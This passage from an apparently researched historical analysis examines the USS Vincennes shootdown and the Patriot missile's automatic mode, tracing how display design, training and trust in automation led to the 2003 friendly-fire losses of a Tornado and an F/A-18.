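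His evidence for the nickname was an encounter on 2 June, the second day of the cruiser's first patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, as international law allowed. Rogers took control of Sides and ordered it to fall in behind the Iranian ship. Robert Hattan, then the captain of Sides, protested that this would inflame the situation, and headquarters released Sides and told Rogers to back off. In his 1992 memoir, *Storm Center*, Rogers dated the encounter 14 June and wrote that he had been the one calming things down. He later conceded to the U.S. Naval Institute that the date was wrong.

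In July 1992 a *Newsweek* cover story, "Sea of Lies", accused the Navy of covering up what had happened. Crowe, by then retired, angrily denied it. TIME's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* credited him with having already refuted one of *Newsweek*'s charges, about secret seizures of Iranian vessels. But testifying to the House Armed Services Committee on 21 July, he conceded that the Aegis tapes showed Vincennes crossing into Iranian waters. He defended the crossing as innocent passage, the right of a ship to transit another country's waters peacefully.

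Crowe also gave the committee a time that Fogarty had left out. The gunboats turned toward Vincennes at 0642Z, after Rogers had received permission to fire at 0641Z. Fogarty's summary puts the turn first, as the sign of hostile intent that justified asking for permission. A Navy camera crew aboard the cruiser had filmed one of the gunboats on the way in, its crew relaxing on deck. The Iranians' return fire came 45 seconds after the cruiser's first shots and fell hundreds of yards short.

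These details matter to the airliner shootdown because the official defense relies so heavily on time pressure. The U.S. Naval Institute case study pointed out that Rogers had been heading for the boats at top speed for half an hour, and that a slower approach would have given him more time to sort out both the boats and the aircraft. On this view, he had far more control over the outcome at 0620Z than at 0653Z, when he had about a minute left and was depending on other people's readings. The critics did not claim that he knowingly fired on an airliner, though many Iranians believe he did, according to Cox.

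### Rogers's defense

Rogers insisted that his ship had never been in Iranian waters, which the tapes contradict. His argument about the track number deserves more attention. Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), draws on several interviews with Rogers and sets out the sequence he described.

Each ship on the data network had its own block of track numbers. The block for Vincennes ran from 4400 to 4576 and included the airliner's first number, 4474. After the computer switched the airliner to 4131, the destroyer Spruance gave 4474 to a Navy A-6, a carrier-based attack jet, and Manchester relayed that track to Vincennes. Rogers said that he then asked, "What is 4474 doing?"

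An operator could answer that question in two ways. Selecting the airliner's symbol with the cursor would have brought up the airliner's data. Typing the four digits brought up the data for the A-6, which was descending and speeding up. In Rogers's account, an operator whom nobody has identified typed the digits. Aegis gave no alert when it changed a track's number, so neither man knew that 4474 now meant a different aircraft.

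Dotterway tested the idea with the 15 readings of range and altitude in Fogarty's timeline. Fourteen of them lie almost on a straight line, with altitude rising as range falls (a correlation of −0.997, where −1 would be a perfect line). Adding the reading for 4474 weakens the correlation to −0.293. This confirms that the reading belongs to a second aircraft, which was already clear from Fogarty's timeline. The statistics cannot show that anybody mistook one aircraft for the other.

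The U.S. Naval Institute case study argues that the second 4474 can't have prompted Rogers's first decision to fire. Rogers had announced that he would fire before the airliner reached 20 miles, and the second 4474 appeared on his ship's displays only at about that point. That is correct, but he then held fire for well over a minute, and a false report of a dive could still have influenced his final decision. The larger weakness is that the crucial question and answer rest on the word of Rogers himself, who had a strong interest in the explanation. The theory also doesn't explain the figure of 7,800 feet, because the other jet was flying much higher.

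### Human error or bad design

According to TIME, when parts of the report leaked before its release, some people in Washington suspected that the Navy was blaming "human error" to protect Aegis, the main defense of its carrier groups. That motive would not make the finding false, and the tapes show that the computer had the aircraft's correct altitude.

People who blame the design accept all of this, but they count the crew as part of the system. In their view, a warship's displays have to work for tired and frightened people in a fight, and if such people are likely to misread a correct number, the system has failed even though every component met its specification. They can agree with Fogarty that Aegis worked as designed and still say this settles very little, because they are questioning the design itself. His own report contains some support for their argument. He wrote that the Navy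 had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons "often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate".

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) traced the displays to how the Navy bought its software. RCA, an electronics company, won the main Aegis contract in 1969 and followed the waterfall model, in which developers write the full requirements first, then design, build and test in sequence. Operators therefore see the system when changing it has become slow and expensive. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA in the mid-1970s, told Ding that the company sent its requirements document to the Navy and then got a single meeting of a few hours. The Pentagon's software standard at the time restricted how designers and users could revise the specifications together.

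Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and recalled "literally screaming" at his boss about it. RCA left the indicator out, and about a decade later operators on Vincennes were still working out altitude trends in their heads.

The testing of Aegis had gaps too. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the military had tested Aegis and five other systems. RCA's test site in New Jersey was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one that went to sea. In the sea trials, threats came from a predictable area, and other aircraft left shortly before each test. Crews could work out roughly when an attack would come, from where and of what type. Because they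 already knew the targets were hostile, the trials measured how well they could shoot but revealed little about whether they could recognize an airliner.

The audit is Ding's best evidence because its interviews took place between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown could have influenced them. Jaffe's story is a recollection from decades later, but it concerns exactly the information the crew got wrong. Ding also observed that the 153-page official report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

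Ding weighed two explanations. Normal accidents theory holds that some accidents are unavoidable in very complex systems where one event quickly sets off another. The reuse of track number 4474 looks like that kind of freak coincidence, but Ding argued that software that renumbers tracks automatically should have alerted the operator, and that a better development process could have caught the problem. The other theory, about high reliability organizations, emphasizes training and experience. *Newsweek* had reported that the cruiser's tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold self-stick notes. Ding argued that even a well-trained crew could have struggled with those displays in combat.

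The displays don't fully explain the error. Montford and at least one other person on Vincennes noticed the climb, and so did the crew of Sides, although they were not fighting gunboats. Golf Whiskey never looked at his readout, so a better number on the same small display would not have helped him. An arrow beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen might have, since the officers were already looking there. The design of the displays therefore explains the error better than stress alone does, because people had to remember the trend and pass it on by voice, and stress affected how they did so. Crowe concluded that even the right trend would not have stopped Rogers.

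### Whether this was automation bias

The Vincennes crew identified the aircraft as an F-14, and Rogers decided to fire based on what people told him. Aegis did not make the identification, recommend an engagement or start a countdown that somebody had to stop. People sometimes cite Vincennes as an example of automation bias, but the label poorly fits the decision to fire, which matters most.

The crew made the opposite error about altitude. The computer displayed it correctly, but the officers believed a colleague instead. Crist noted that Rogers did not normally use his own readout, because he thought his operators were better trained to read one. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on the computer's data alone, which implies that Rogers relied on the computer too little.

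Parts of the story do involve misplaced trust in a display, although the content came from a person. Once an operator had tagged the track "F-14", the word stayed on the large screen in the same form as the system's own measurements. The tag did not show how thin the evidence for it was, so people who saw it had no easy way to tell a guess from a measurement.

The reputation of Aegis had a similar effect outside the ship. Fogarty listed Less's confidence in the system among the reasons Less agreed to the engagement. Carlson, who could see the aircraft climbing, told himself that Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and "must know something I don't know". Both men trusted conclusions that came from the cruiser's crew, believing they came from a superior machine. The Aegis data would have supported Carlson's observation that the aircraft was climbing.

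If Rogers's account of track 4474 is true, that event also counts as automation bias, which includes missing what a machine fails to flag. He says the software changed the track number without an alert, and the crew went on using the old one. All of these cases involve trusting what seemed to be the machine's information rather than obeying its advice. A remedy that simply taught crews to be more skeptical of the computer could have made the altitude error more likely.

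### The research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects people who work with systems like Aegis, and consider whether a psychological profile could help select them. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure how human players performed at peak overload. Fogarty also proposed that some target drones in exercises fly like airliners, with matching transponder codes and close to simulated attackers, so that crews would practice holding fire as well as firing.

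Psychologists who testified to Congress in 1988 thought the work had to begin before a ship had a crew. According to Ding, Richard Pew, speaking for the American Psychological Association, said that engineers decide what to automate when they define a system's basic architecture. He called for better ways to analyze, at that stage, how the operator and the system would perform together.

The Navy's main response was a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, which began in 1990. Its researchers ran Navy officers through simulated air defense problems in which it was unclear who was hostile. One group built a prototype display that drew an aircraft's altitude over time as a line, so nobody had to remember the previous reading. The display also listed the evidence for and against each possible identification, which made a weak case easier to notice than if it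 had shown only a single tag. Another group trained teams to pass on important information before anyone asked for it and to review their own mistakes after each exercise.

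## Patriot's automatic mode before the 2003 war

While the Navy was studying how crews make decisions under stress, the Army was leaving more of Patriot's decisions to the computer. In 1984, the Army advised crews to keep the system out of automatic mode. By 2003, when Patriot crews shot down two allied jets, automatic was the usual mode against ballistic missiles.

### The Safeguard logic

Hawley worked on development studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the first batteries entered service. Automatic mode seemed to him so unlike the rest of the system that he asked an engineer at the main contractor where its logic came from. The engineer said the designers had adapted it from Safeguard, the first American defense against long-range nuclear missiles, which the Army operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's crew needed permission to begin, but the computer then ran most of the battle.

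Hawley considered this design reasonable for Safeguard, which had to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. A needless launch would have wasted an interceptor, while a missed nuclear warhead could have detonated, so it made sense for the computer to fire readily. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it may share with airliners and returning fighters. Ambiguous tracks are more common there, and a needless launch can kill a friendly crew.

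Hawley called Patriot's automatic logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Those cases fell to the operators, if they had the time and skill. But automatic mode gave operators few "decision leverage points", his term for places where a person could influence an engagement while the computer was processing it.

Some people in the Army wanted to use Patriot's automatic mode, and others opposed it. The early studies supported the opponents, at least for defense against aircraft, and the first guidance followed those studies. The designers kept the mode because they already had it from Safeguard and because it might be useful in a war with the Soviet Union.

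Hawley dates the turn toward automatic mode to 1991, but the U.S. Army had probably begun to soften its position earlier. Under the 1987 field manual, operators chose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures. The manual also described Patriot as the Army's first "fully automated, software-driven" air defense weapon.

### The switch in 1991

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had only three PAC-2 missiles, the version meant for stopping ballistic missiles. By January 1991 it had 480, according to Hildreth's 1992 study for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. At that point, no crew had ever used Patriot against a Scud.

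A Scud flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, two and a half times as fast as the quickest aircraft that Patriot's designers had in mind. In figures from Norman Friedman's 1991 book *Desert Victory*, which PBS reproduced, Patriot radars generally detected Scuds at about 70 miles and batteries engaged them at 10 to 20 miles. At full speed, a Scud covers about 1.04 miles a second:

50 miles ÷ 1.04 miles per second ≈ 48 seconds

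A crew that wanted to engage a ballistic missile at 20 miles had less than a minute after detection, compared with two minutes for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour. Hawley argued that engaging a ballistic missile was too complex and quick for people to direct each step, and units went to war in automatic mode.

Problems appeared almost at once. The air campaign began on 17 January 1991, and at first soldiers in Patriot units had no role in deciding whether to fire, according to *False Alarms and False Targets*, a later U.S. Department of Defense review of missile alerts in the war. On 18 January, a battery near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, got credit for the first interception of a Scud, but Iraq's first real missile attack on the area came two days later. The review found only one record from the time that correctly called the reports of the 18 January attack an error.

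Twenty false targets had been counted by 23 January. Patriot batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at them, depending on the report. The main cause was stray signals from American equipment, such as radar planes and the jamming pods on fighters. These signals entered the Patriot radar through its open back, and flawed software treated them as targets. Technicians changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the radars.

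Units also switched to what U.S. Department of Defense reviewers called manual mode, in which operators decided when to fire. The change probably came about a week into the air war, since the reviewers relied partly on an Army summary of engagement modes dated 24 January. According to *The Patriot Missile. Performance in the Gulf War Reviewed* (Simon, 1996), the Israeli military analyst Reuven Pedatzur thought that switching to manual helped somewhat with targeting. The reviewers found no launches at false targets after 23 January and presumed that the repairs were responsible, but the change of mode came at about the same time and may have helped too.

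This complicates Hawley's argument that Scuds made automatic mode necessary. If operators decided when to fire for much of the war, people could take part in at least some engagements with ballistic missiles. Satellites often alerted crews, typically six or seven minutes before the engagement, so a crew could be ready when the track appeared. However, Iraq was not firing the large salvos that Hawley feared would overwhelm a crew.

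Hawley also heard reports that batteries in automatic mode had nearly fired on friendly aircraft several times after classification or identification errors. He described these reports as anecdotal and gave no number.

### The missed Scud at Dhahran

The deadliest Iraqi attack of the war involved the opposite error. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers, and the Patriot battery covering the area never fired. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, and converting the count for calculations introduced a small error that grew the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours the timing was off by a third of a second, which shifted the radar's search area by 687 meters, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors. Israeli data had revealed the problem two weeks earlier. On 21 February the Patriot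 project office warned users about very long running times but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), and GAO found that it reached Dhahran on the 26th. The battalion commander, Major Larry Hollars, watched the Scud approach on a monitor in his bunker and saw that the battery was not tracking it. Changing the mode would not have helped, because neither a computer nor a crew can engage a missile that the system is not tracking.

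### The lessons the Army took from the war

During the Gulf War, officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed every Scud it engaged. The Army later reduced its claim several times, and by 1992 it had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed only 25 percent of the Scud warheads it targeted, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of success in about 9 percent of engagements. Patriot's defenders replied that ordinary video could make a hit look like a miss, and that the Scuds had done much less damage than their warheads should have caused. A scholarly review, *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (1999), rejected most of the objections to the video evidence and found that the video flatly contradicted the Army's scores.

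The dispute matters because crews and commanders formed their opinion of the computer during that war, and crews learned to trust it partly because of its inflated reports of success. Patriot had no way to detect whether a missile had hit its target. The computer recorded a "probable kill" whenever a missile exploded near the target's predicted position, even if the missile was too far away to do much damage. On their first day, batteries in Israel reported hits on missiles that went on to explode on the ground. The House committee found that at least 71 of the 158 Patriots used in the war (45 percent) were fired at debris or false targets.

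The Army's assessment of the war also left out much of the evidence against automatic mode. The assessment covered how many Scud warheads Patriot had destroyed, and Hildreth listed the automatic launches at false targets among the questions about the wider system that it did not try to answer. Patriot's failure to fire at Dhahran had contributed to the deaths of 28 soldiers, while the false launches had brought down no friendly aircraft. Hawley does not cite Dhahran as a reason for the Army's later choices, but this difference in outcomes would have made automatic mode look safer.

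In his account, the Army came home "very full of itself", and its pride in Patriot turned into complacency. By 1992 it intended to keep using automatic mode, so sometime after January 1991 it had returned to the practice that its units had abandoned during the war.

### Hawley's warning in 1992

Hawley was then working on a project about automation in command and control at Fort Bliss, Texas, the home of the Army's air defense school. After reading the research on how people work with automated machines, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but without success. He then set out his case in a paper, "The Human Side of Automation: Lessons for Air Defense Command and Control".

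Hawley argued that automation changes an operator's job from controlling each engagement to watching a machine do it. People are poor at staying alert for hours when nothing unusual happens, and a long run of successes makes them less likely to check the machine's work. They also lose practice at controlling engagements manually, so they are slower to notice a problem and take over. Hawley concluded that a more automated system often needs better-trained operators, because they must understand how the computer reaches its decisions to know when to overrule it.

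The project ended late that year, and Hawley moved on to other work. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The officer's claim is hard to check because the 1992 version was unpublished, and the Army Research Laboratory issued the paper only in 2005, with two co-authors. But the research behind the paper already existed in 1992, and the Army could have consulted it without Hawley's help.

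### Cuts in experience and training

Hawley recalled that after the 1991 war the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training, though he gave no figures. The usual system of assignments put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries' control stations and the battalion center, where they would have to overrule the computer if it made a mistake.

Patriot crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to move and set up the equipment, by repeating a routine until they could do it well. The Army then judged them on those routines. Hawley (2007) pointed out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a crew could master the routines and believe it was ready for combat without having learned to work through an unfamiliar problem.

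Operators were also gradually becoming supervisors, as each upgrade gave the computer more to do. MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it, was supposed to catch problems of this kind. But its early reviews of Patriot concentrated on controls, symbols and users' opinions, and later ones were much the same. When tests revealed problems with how people performed, officials often blamed training and said that units could fix the problems later. Hawley found that most of those fixes never happened.

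### Tests and exercises before 2003

A series of operational tests, in which soldiers use a weapon in simulated combat, showed that Patriot's automatic logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley did not date these tests or say how often the errors occurred. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later software and kept looking for technical solutions, including artificial intelligence. In the meantime, they assumed that operators would make up for the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. The crews' training and written procedures did not cover the fault either.

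Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports, citing a military spokesperson, that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" during a joint evaluation by the armed services in March 2000. The spokesperson said simulated engagements of friendly forces also occurred in an April 2002 exercise, but did not say how many. People in the military therefore knew of the danger before the war. The spokesperson did not say how many friendly aircraft Patriot had handled correctly, so we can't tell how common the errors were, or whether the computer or the crew made them.

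The Army had also held only four operational tests of its newest missile, the PAC-3, before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Two of the seven PAC-3s in those tests destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Like the Aegis trials before the Vincennes shootdown, these tests provided little evidence of whether a crew could recognize a friendly aircraft.

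### What crews had learned by 2003

Patriot's users still believed that the computer would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. This belief was especially dangerous because a ballistic missile has no pilot and no transponder to answer an IFF query. Once the computer had classified a track as a missile, a crew that trusted the label had little reason to ask whether the object might be friendly and would think it had only seconds to act.

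Hawley described the culture of the Patriot force as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question," words that probably come from the Army's classified inquiry into the shootdowns.

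## The three Patriot incidents of March and April 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, they had 41 American and 13 allied Patriot batteries in eight countries. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), which gives those figures, credited Patriot with stopping all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. American units also shot down two friendly jets. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, so the risk to any one flight was about one in 20,000. But American units made only 11 engagements, so 18 percent of them were fratricides, as Hawley calculated.

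No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a crew that saw an aircraft on its screen had little reason to fire. In both shootdowns, however, the screen showed the friendly aircraft as a missile.

Patriot crews in Kuwait saw false missile tracks on their screens for weeks before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station, Riggs (2004) described what he saw while embedded with one Patriot battalion. Soldiers in its operations center were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. They told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews couldn't practice recognizing them. A battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem, but an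 internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. At least one battalion therefore had good reason to doubt the computer before the war.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Greenwich time), a Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710 as it returned to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board shared information with US Army investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

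The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system began tracking the Tornado. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to an IFF query. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defense, and they fired. Their missile was a PAC-2, the older type that explodes near its target, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

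The computer recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as its pilot began descending toward the base, because it was then losing height and approaching the radar without answering IFF queries, much as a missile would. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

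Tighter criteria would also have carried a risk, since a battery that failed to recognize a real anti-radiation missile could lose its radar and leave troops unprotected. That risk was probably small in this war, because such missiles normally come from aircraft and Iraq was not flying any. The crew could not know so early in the war that Iraq's aircraft would stay grounded, but a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace could have told them whether any were flying at that moment.

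### The time the crew had

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board put it at about one minute. Hawley, whose team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people at Fort Bliss in 2004, put it at less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, gives three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the jet, but that includes the missile's flight.

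These figures may measure different things. The minute could run from when the symbol appeared to the last moment for a useful shot, and the ten seconds from the end of the crew's checks to the launch. That is a guess, because none of the three accounts explains how the times were measured.

The difference matters because the board also found that, if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An aircraft approaching a runway levels off and turns, while a missile homing on a radar keeps flying toward it. With a minute to decide, the crew could have watched the track and still had time to shoot, but with less than ten seconds, waiting would have risked their lives if the label was right.

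The board did not blame the crew for failing to wait. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. The board's eight contributory factors included the broad classification criteria and, as a single factor, the firing doctrine and training.

### The other contributory factors

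The board also criticized the rules of engagement as not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had classified as a missile. The Cove adds that the battery was under "weapons tight", which permits fire at tracks labeled hostile. This rule was not an independent check on the classification because both rested on the same evidence, so a friendly jet misclassified as a missile would also meet the rule for firing.

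The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. They were operating autonomously, meaning they could fire without asking anyone. The board thought a better view of the wider operation would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder. According to The Cove, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. Seeing the two return together would have been a strong hint that both were friendly.

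The battery's IFF procedures were also weak. Its equipment for encrypted Mode 4 queries worked throughout, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using in Iraq. The board suspected that the battery's poor communications had made the codes harder to obtain. Under the logic in the 1987 field manual, a valid Mode 1 reply would have put the launch on hold.

The Tornado probably could not have sent one, though. The ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during the mission. It considered a power supply failure the most likely explanation, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. A power supply failure would presumably have disabled every mode, in which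 case the missing codes made no difference, but they would have mattered if the fault affected Mode 4 alone.

The IFF fault was a contributory factor, since a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, either by accident or on purpose. There was evidence that he had checked the switches at the right times, but a switch can be set correctly while the transponder has no power. The head of RAF Strike Command later called for a live test of every aircraft's IFF after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

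Transponders also failed to respond more often than the computer's criteria implied. An Army lessons-learned briefing said electronic identification had "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Earlier tests and exercises in the region had shown that too few aircraft could be positively identified, partly because too many simultaneous queries overloaded the transponders.

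The last two factors concerned planning. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem, but those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. A different route might have kept the jet from descending toward a battery. Another procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew that didn't know about the failure could not use it. The board found that the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were also misleading.

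All eight factors were in place before the symbol appeared on the screen. The crew could then only shoot or wait, and their training, rules and fear of a missile all inclined them to shoot.

American and British officials gave these findings different weight. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. In Parliament, the British defense minister Caplin (2004) listed the transponder along with the broad criteria and the weak rules, and said that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing because transponders fail, and a defense that treats aircraft without a transponder signal as missiles will eventually fire at a friendly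 one.

According to Riggs, the battery that would later shoot down the F/A-18 first heard that the dead airmen were at fault. If the crew believed this, the earlier shootdown gave them no new reason to question what their own screen showed.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was shot down (local time), a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The Associated Press reported that the pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, and it had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. If this explanation, which comes from a single press report, is right, nobody was at the console to veto a launch.

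The pilot's radar-warning receiver could alert him that a radar was tracking his jet. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a surface-to-air missile radar had found him, but may not have known it was a Patriot radar. The pilot might have mistaken it for an Iraqi one. He could not have used IFF to check, because it does not let a pilot query a radar on the ground.

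Like the Patriot crew that had fired on the Tornado, the pilot had a warning of an attack, little time and no reliable way to tell friend from enemy, and he fired in self-defense at his own side. But the Patriot crew's screen had shown a missile that did not exist, while the pilot's receiver correctly indicated that a radar had locked on to him. His only mistake, if he made one, was about whose radar it was.

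According to a popular account of the incident on the website Trench Art, the air-war historian Benjamin Lambeth wrote that many allied pilots thought Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. When a Patriot radar locked on, pilots had to maneuver hard, release chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) and call controllers to get the battery to stop. One F-16 pilot was unapologetic about the loss of the Patriot radar, saying, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." The Air Force maintained that the F-16 pilot who fired on it, a different man, had not known that the radar was American.

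Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* quotes a Central Command spokesman as saying that "all parties involved executed according to their training". He denied that the incident pointed to a fault in Patriot. But if the soldiers and the pilot all followed their training and still attacked each other, something was wrong with the procedures. The incident also gave Patriot crews a real case of an anti-radiation missile hitting a battery, which was perhaps another reason to fire quickly the next time they saw the symbol for such a missile.

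### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted what Hawley called a "second look" before a battery could fire, but they did not want to give up automatic mode. So they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer would go on detecting, classifying and selecting targets as before, but no missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to ready. The change gave Patriot crews two separate settings that together determined what would happen to a target:

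| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The system fires if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | No launch | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers are on standby, no missile fires in either mode, so a person who looks only at the launchers cannot tell which mode is in use. In semi-automatic mode, bringing the launchers to ready prepares them to fire, but the operator still has to decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the same step fires the missile if the computer has already selected a target.

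Commanders had therefore given people back the power to authorize a launch, but through the standby setting, which normally meant something else. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley wrote that standby was not a good way to prevent automatic launches and that the Army later replaced it with a setting that requires operators' explicit consent. That article says the practice of using standby began after both shootdowns, but his 2017 account says it began after the first and was in use during the second.

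### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of them. Patriot batteries in the area were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north, and intelligence officers had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads there.

Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. One battery took White's jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command center, which labeled the track as a missile too. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy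 Jet* (2004).

Riggs, relying on unnamed Army sources, reported that soldiers in the second battery, called Echo, saw a symbol unlike any of the false tracks they had learned to distrust. In this account, the display showed that several batteries were tracking the object, gave a launch point in Iraq, and predicted an impact on Echo's own position.

Several batteries reporting the same missile would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each radar mistakenly shows a missile once in 100 chances. Two would make the same mistake by coincidence once in 10,000. But if whatever causes the mistake on one radar also causes it on its neighbor half the time, both are wrong once in 200, or 50 times as often. The batteries did share the same design, and there is reason to think they shared a source of error. Hawley wrote that investigators later traced the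 false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. According to MIT Technology Review, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, suspected that batteries standing close together were picking up each other's signals. If so, adding batteries made false tracks more likely and also made them look better confirmed.

In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command center then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush. The computer already had a target, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

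Other accounts support him on the order itself. Riggs's sources said an officer at the center told Echo to bring up its launchers, which set off an automatic launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* cites the Central Command summary, in which the center ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles followed. According to the summary, the staff violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but it does not specify which ones.

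The evidence about the director's intention is weaker. According to the same summary, the center's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which sounds as if they meant to shoot, and The Washington Post reported that the center had ordered the launch. Hawley had studied the inquiry documents and talked to members of the Army's investigating team, so his version deserves weight, but he published it 14 years after the event. The director may also have expected to fire a few seconds later, after one more check, but even then the launch came before he had decided on it.

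An operator could have pressed a tab on the console to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources said that the missiles had launched before anyone at Echo did so. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery, Alpha, saw the other F/A-18's track change from unknown to ballistic missile. They also received an order to launch, but they were farther back and had more time, and they held fire to study the flight data. That pilot returned safely to the carrier. If the story is accurate, soldiers from the same force, using the same equipment, caught the error when they had time to check the data.

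There was almost no time to correct the mistake after the launch. White radioed that he had seen two flashes through his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds, Navy officials told his father. The account appears in a news report on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004). An Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias. In those few seconds, the director would have had to realize that missiles were flying, work out that the track was false and order the missiles destroyed. Central Command announced that nobody would face disciplinary action.

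### How the missiles reached the jet

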